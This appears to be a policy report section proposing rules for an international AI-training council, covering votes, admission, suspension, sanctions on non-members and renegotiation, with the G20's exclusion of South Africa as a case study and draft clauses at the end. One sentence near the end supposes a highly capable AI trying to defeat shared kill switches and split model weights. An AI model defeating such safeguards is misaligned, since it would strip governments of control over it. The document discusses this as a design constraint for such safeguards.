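The table applies this reasoning to the 15-seat council, assuming that each member has one vote and that the council limits AI training but does not build AI.

| Decision | Rule | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
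| Approve a budget or appoint staff | Eight votes | Any eight members |
| Accept an inspector's finding | Accepted unless ten members vote against it | Any ten members |
| Extend a temporary halt | Ten votes | Any six members |
| Raise the training limit | Ten votes, including the United States and China | Either superpower, or any six members |

The United States and China would probably each demand a veto over halts as well. If each had one, the council could extend a halt in either country only if that country agreed. Grouping the two, as the Seabed Authority does with its large consumers, would let them block a halt only when both opposed it. Each would then have to accept that the other could help stop its developers. They might agree to this if each cared more about stopping a dangerous run in the other country than about protecting its own runs.

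## Write the rules for joining, suspension and review

The United States will host the G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported in October that the American guest list leaves out South Africa, a founding member, and adds Poland, a non-member. An AI body could face a similar dispute within a few years, because its members' importance will change and some will fall out with each other.

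### South Africa and the Miami summit

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the American reasons in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025). He wrote that South Africa's economy had fallen out of the world's top 20 while Poland's had entered it. He also objected to South Africa's racial quotas, its land policy and its relations with Iran, and accused it of ignoring American objections to joint texts when it hosted the G20 in 2025.

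Some of the American accusations are false. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) calls Donald Trump's claim of a genocide against white farmers baseless. It adds that South Africa's expropriation law does not mention race and that the government has not used it to take any land.

The argument about size is more serious, because the G20's 19 member countries have not changed since 1999. But Spain and the Netherlands have larger economies than Poland, and neither is a member in its own right. Sunny K S (2026) also points out in *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* that the group does not admit or remove countries as their economic rank changes.

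*SA formally asks fellow G20 members to object to its exclusion* (Fabricius, 2025) reports that South Africa asked the other G20 members to raise its exclusion at the first preparatory meeting in December 2025. South Africa argued that barring a member is different from choosing to stay away, as the United States had done in Johannesburg. China, Britain, Germany, France, Canada, Brazil, the European Union and the African Union supported South Africa, according to sources quoted in *Several G20 members privately objected to the US excluding SA* (Fabricius, 2025). The American representative replied that the decision was final. The United States also suspended the "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. This arrangement would have kept South Africa involved.

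These objections had few consequences for Washington. *Trump's G-20 at his Miami golf resort will be an invite-only event* (Skolimowski, Martin and Cele, 2025) said the other members could either ignore the insult or risk tariffs and technology embargoes. When foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October 2026, European governments attended, Poland came as a guest and South Africa was absent.

### What the lack of a written rule allowed

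South African officials say that the G20 can exclude a member only by consensus. The G20 has no charter with this rule, and in *Exclusion and support*, Fabricius described it to EWN as only a "general feeling".

That feeling was enough to stop a host from excluding a member's leader in 2014. After Russia annexed Crimea, Australia considered barring Vladimir Putin from the G20 summit it was hosting in Brisbane. The foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that no member of the G20 could "unilaterally determine its nature and character", according to DIRCO's *Chairperson's Statement on the BRICS Foreign Ministers Meeting* (2014). The G20 Research Group records that these countries refused to let Australia disinvite him. The same custom did not restrain the United States, probably because other members have much more to lose from a quarrel with it than with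 Australia.

The United States could in effect suspend a G20 member for a year by withholding invitations, without a vote or a hearing. Rubio promised South Africa a seat once it had made "the tough decisions needed to fix its broken system", but the US government alone would judge whether it had. South Africa expects to return when Britain hosts in 2027, but Sidiropoulos (2025) warns in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* that the ban sets a precedent for later hosts.

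Poland's participation in the G20 shows how a host can also get around the rules for admission. The United States supports permanent membership for Poland, but every member, including Russia, must agree (Interia Biznes, *Departament Stanu USA popiera stałe członkostwo Polski w grupie G20*, 2026). Poland's foreign minister nevertheless told Rzeczpospolita that the country would keep taking part until at least 2029 (*Świetne wiadomości ws. Polski w G20*, 2026). A series of friendly hosts can therefore give a country most of the benefits of membership by inviting it.

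Excluding a country from a body with binding votes could change the result of a vote, while missing a summit that produces non-binding texts does limited harm. Suppose a council of 15 needs two thirds of its members to extend a halt to a training run, but can suspend a member by simple majority. If eight members want to extend the halt, they are two votes short. If they first suspend three opponents, only 12 members remain, and eight votes are enough. To prevent this, a treaty should make suspension harder than any other decision and keep the required number of votes at ten however many members are suspended.

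### Four ways to admit a member

| Entry rule | Example | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Open to any state | WAICO, subject to its Council's approval | States join for the votes or benefits and do not comply |
| Vote of existing members | NATO; the G20 by custom | One member blocks an applicant over an unrelated dispute |
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI | Members reinterpret the values to favour their allies |
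| Technical standard | Belfield's proposed chip agreement | The authors set the standard to suit themselves, or it goes out of date |

Even a rule that admits "any state" has to define a state. If the body accepted only UN members, it would exclude Taiwan. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by also admitting separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined on that basis in 2002. An AI body could use the same wording, since it would mainly need Taiwan for its control over exports.

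A vote on admission lets members keep out a state they distrust, but requiring unanimity also lets each member demand concessions in return for its approval. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 and joined only in March 2024, mainly because Turkey and Hungary delayed their approval. A two-thirds vote would reduce any single member's power to block an applicant, although members might still reject a qualified applicant to avoid sharing their influence.

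Tests based on values can justify closer cooperation, but they are easy to change after a country has joined. Rubio invited South Africa to "rejoin the family of prosperous and free nations", a standard that several countries on the Miami list might fail. A values test could also exclude China, which would be a problem for a body that limits AI training.

A technical standard is easier to check. It might require a government to admit inspectors and have the legal power to stop a training run. But numbers in a standard can go out of date quickly. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members. A company whose value then fell to $900 billion would need to know whether it was still a member. A government could also meet a standard by passing good laws that nobody enforces.

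A body that limits training should probably admit by default any country that meets a technical standard. Each new member removes a place where a developer could carry out a banned run, so the burden should fall on those who want to keep an applicant out. An independent panel could check whether the applicant meets the standard, and the applicant would then join unless two thirds of the members objected. A joint laboratory has more reason to require a vote in favour, because a hostile member could steal from it.

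### How to treat countries that stay out

Under MacAskill's proposal, non-members that stop training frontier models are "in good standing". They receive equity, cheap access to models and a promise that members will respect their sovereignty. Other non-members lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill describes this as an enforcement mechanism that gives non-members a reason to meet minimal safety standards.

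By one test, an offer is coercive if refusing it leaves a country worse off than if nobody had made the offer. Equity and cheap access are incentives by this test, because a country that declines them keeps what it had. The trade ban is coercive, because most countries already buy chips, cloud computing and software from the likely members and would lose that supply by refusing to join.

The ban would also become harsher over time, because it covers AI-generated products as well as AI itself. Once companies used AGI widely, nearly everything they sold might count as AI-generated, and a ban that began with chips and software could become an almost complete trade embargo.

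Members should promise to respect every country's sovereignty, whatever its standing in the body. The UN Charter already forbids states from using force against one another's territory or independence. If members promise restraint only to countries in good standing, the others could reasonably take the promise as a threat.

Some coercion may still be justified, since a dangerous training run in one country could harm people everywhere. The case for it is strongest when the penalty is closely related to the danger. Denying advanced chips to a country that hosts a banned run would make the next run harder, while cutting off its hospitals' diagnostic software would mostly hurt patients. The bargain would also burden some countries far more than others. Togo would give up nothing it can do today, whereas China would have to stop its leading developers and would have had no part in writing the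 terms.

Whoever judges whether a country is in good standing would have great power over outsiders. Unless MacAskill's treaty lists the loss of good standing among the major decisions, the United States could use its majority of the votes to impose it alone, much as it excluded South Africa from the G20 summit in Miami.

Other countries might also gain financially from such a decision. If all UN members shared the equity reserved for countries in good standing, China's portion would be worth about $9 billion at cost in a $1 trillion project. If China lost its standing, the other members might divide that portion among themselves. The project could remove this incentive by holding a country's equity in trust until it complied again.

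A fairer procedure would separate judging the evidence from voting on the penalty. Inspectors would report whether a banned run had taken place, and an independent panel would decide whether the evidence met a published test. If it did, the council could choose a penalty from a fixed list, but would have to lift it once the panel found that the breach had ended. Non-members would still have no vote on the rules, but they would know what the members required of them.

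### How Intelsat replaced its first terms

A body can start with a few countries on temporary terms and promise to negotiate permanent terms later. Intelsat did this in 1964, when the United States chose to negotiate with a few allies because a small group would agree faster. According to Forethought, the United States had to commit to these later negotiations in return for a quick deal that favoured it.

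The interim agreements required the governing committee to report on the alternatives and the US government to call a conference afterwards. They also required the permanent agreement to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let all parties contribute to policy.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1968 | The governing committee submits its report |
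| February 1969 | The first conference opens, with other nations observing |
| Early 1970 | Japan and Australia propose a compromise at the second conference |
| May 1971 | The final conference agrees the text |
| February 1973 | The new terms take effect, after two thirds of members have signed |
| 1979 | The American company COMSAT finishes handing over management |

The promise worked, and the United States lost its dominant position, as it had expected. But four years passed between the first conference and the new terms, and the old terms applied throughout. Transferring management took another six years.

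A weaker promise of review can fail, as the UN Charter's did. Many smaller states disliked the Security Council veto in 1945 and obtained a clause putting a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold one, but it never has. The clause set no deadline for new terms, and any change would have needed the consent of all five permanent members.

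### Why early members of an AI body might not honour the promise

The United States still needed its partners when Intelsat's permanent terms came up for negotiation. Forethought notes that a global system needed ground stations in other countries, which required some foreign consent. The United States also wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Breaking its promise would have damaged the network and undermined its reason for building it.

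Advanced AI could remove this kind of dependence. At first, a joint project would need Dutch machines, Korean memory and foreign researchers. If the project succeeded, AI might do the researchers' work and help the leading member replace its suppliers. The allies would then be asking for more power when they had least to offer. The strongest member might use the talks to demand more votes.

MacAskill's treaty is also temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee could decide when they had reached AGI. A deadline is better than a promise with no date, but five years could be far too long. In one scenario MacAskill discusses, the economy doubles every year, so it would be 32 times as large after five years. A country that had gained little from that growth would have almost no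 bargaining power.

The allies would do better to negotiate before AGI, while the project still needs them. One option is to reopen the treaty before any training run ten times larger than the last. The treaty should also specify what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue, members who like them can wait. Barring the project from starting larger runs until members agree on new terms would give those who most want to proceed a reason to compromise. If the United States refuses such a rule, the other founders should put very little trust in a promise to share power later.

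MacAskill's physical safeguards could also help. If several governments held working kill switches and parts of the encrypted model weights, they would keep some power after AGI arrived. These safeguards would have to keep working even if a much more capable AI and the government hosting it tried to defeat them.

### Draft clauses

These clauses are for the 15-seat council that limits training, with seats reserved for the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The numbers are only starting points for negotiation.

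The exit clause is strict because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The clause on reserved seats moves them without a vote, so that no country can block a change as the United States can at the IMF. It also requires a clear margin before a seat moves, so that small differences in the data don't change who holds it.

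1. **Entry.** Any state or separate customs territory may join if it admits inspectors and has a law under which it can stop a training run. An independent panel shall check this within 90 days. The applicant then becomes a member unless two thirds of the members vote against it within 30 days.
2. **Attendance.** A host may not exclude a member from a meeting. If it refuses entry to a member's delegates, the secretariat shall move the meeting to another country or hold it online.
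3. **Suspension.** The council may suspend a member's vote only if the panel finds that the member has blocked an inspection or allowed a banned training run. The member may reply first. Suspension needs eleven votes and ends after six months unless the council renews it. It does not reduce the votes needed for other decisions, end inspections or remove a veto over raising the training limit.
4. **Exit.** A member may leave with twelve months' notice. It loses access to confidential information at once, but its other duties continue until the notice expires. Inspectors may continue to check any chips it obtained through membership.
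5. **Non-members.** Members shall not use AI to violate any state's sovereignty. They may withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from a non-member if the panel finds that it has allowed a banned training run, and shall resume supplies when the panel finds that the breach has ended.
6. **Reserved seats.** On 1 March each year, the secretariat shall reassign the five reserved seats using data for the previous 31 December. Two go to the countries with the most AI compute running on their territory. The others go to the leading supplier countries of advanced lithography machines, AI processors and high-bandwidth memory. A challenger must exceed the current holder's figure by at least a tenth. Any veto passes with the seat.
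7. **Renegotiation.** Members shall begin talks on a new treaty after three years, or before any tenfold increase in the training limit if that comes first. The council may not raise the limit from the start of the talks until the new terms take effect.
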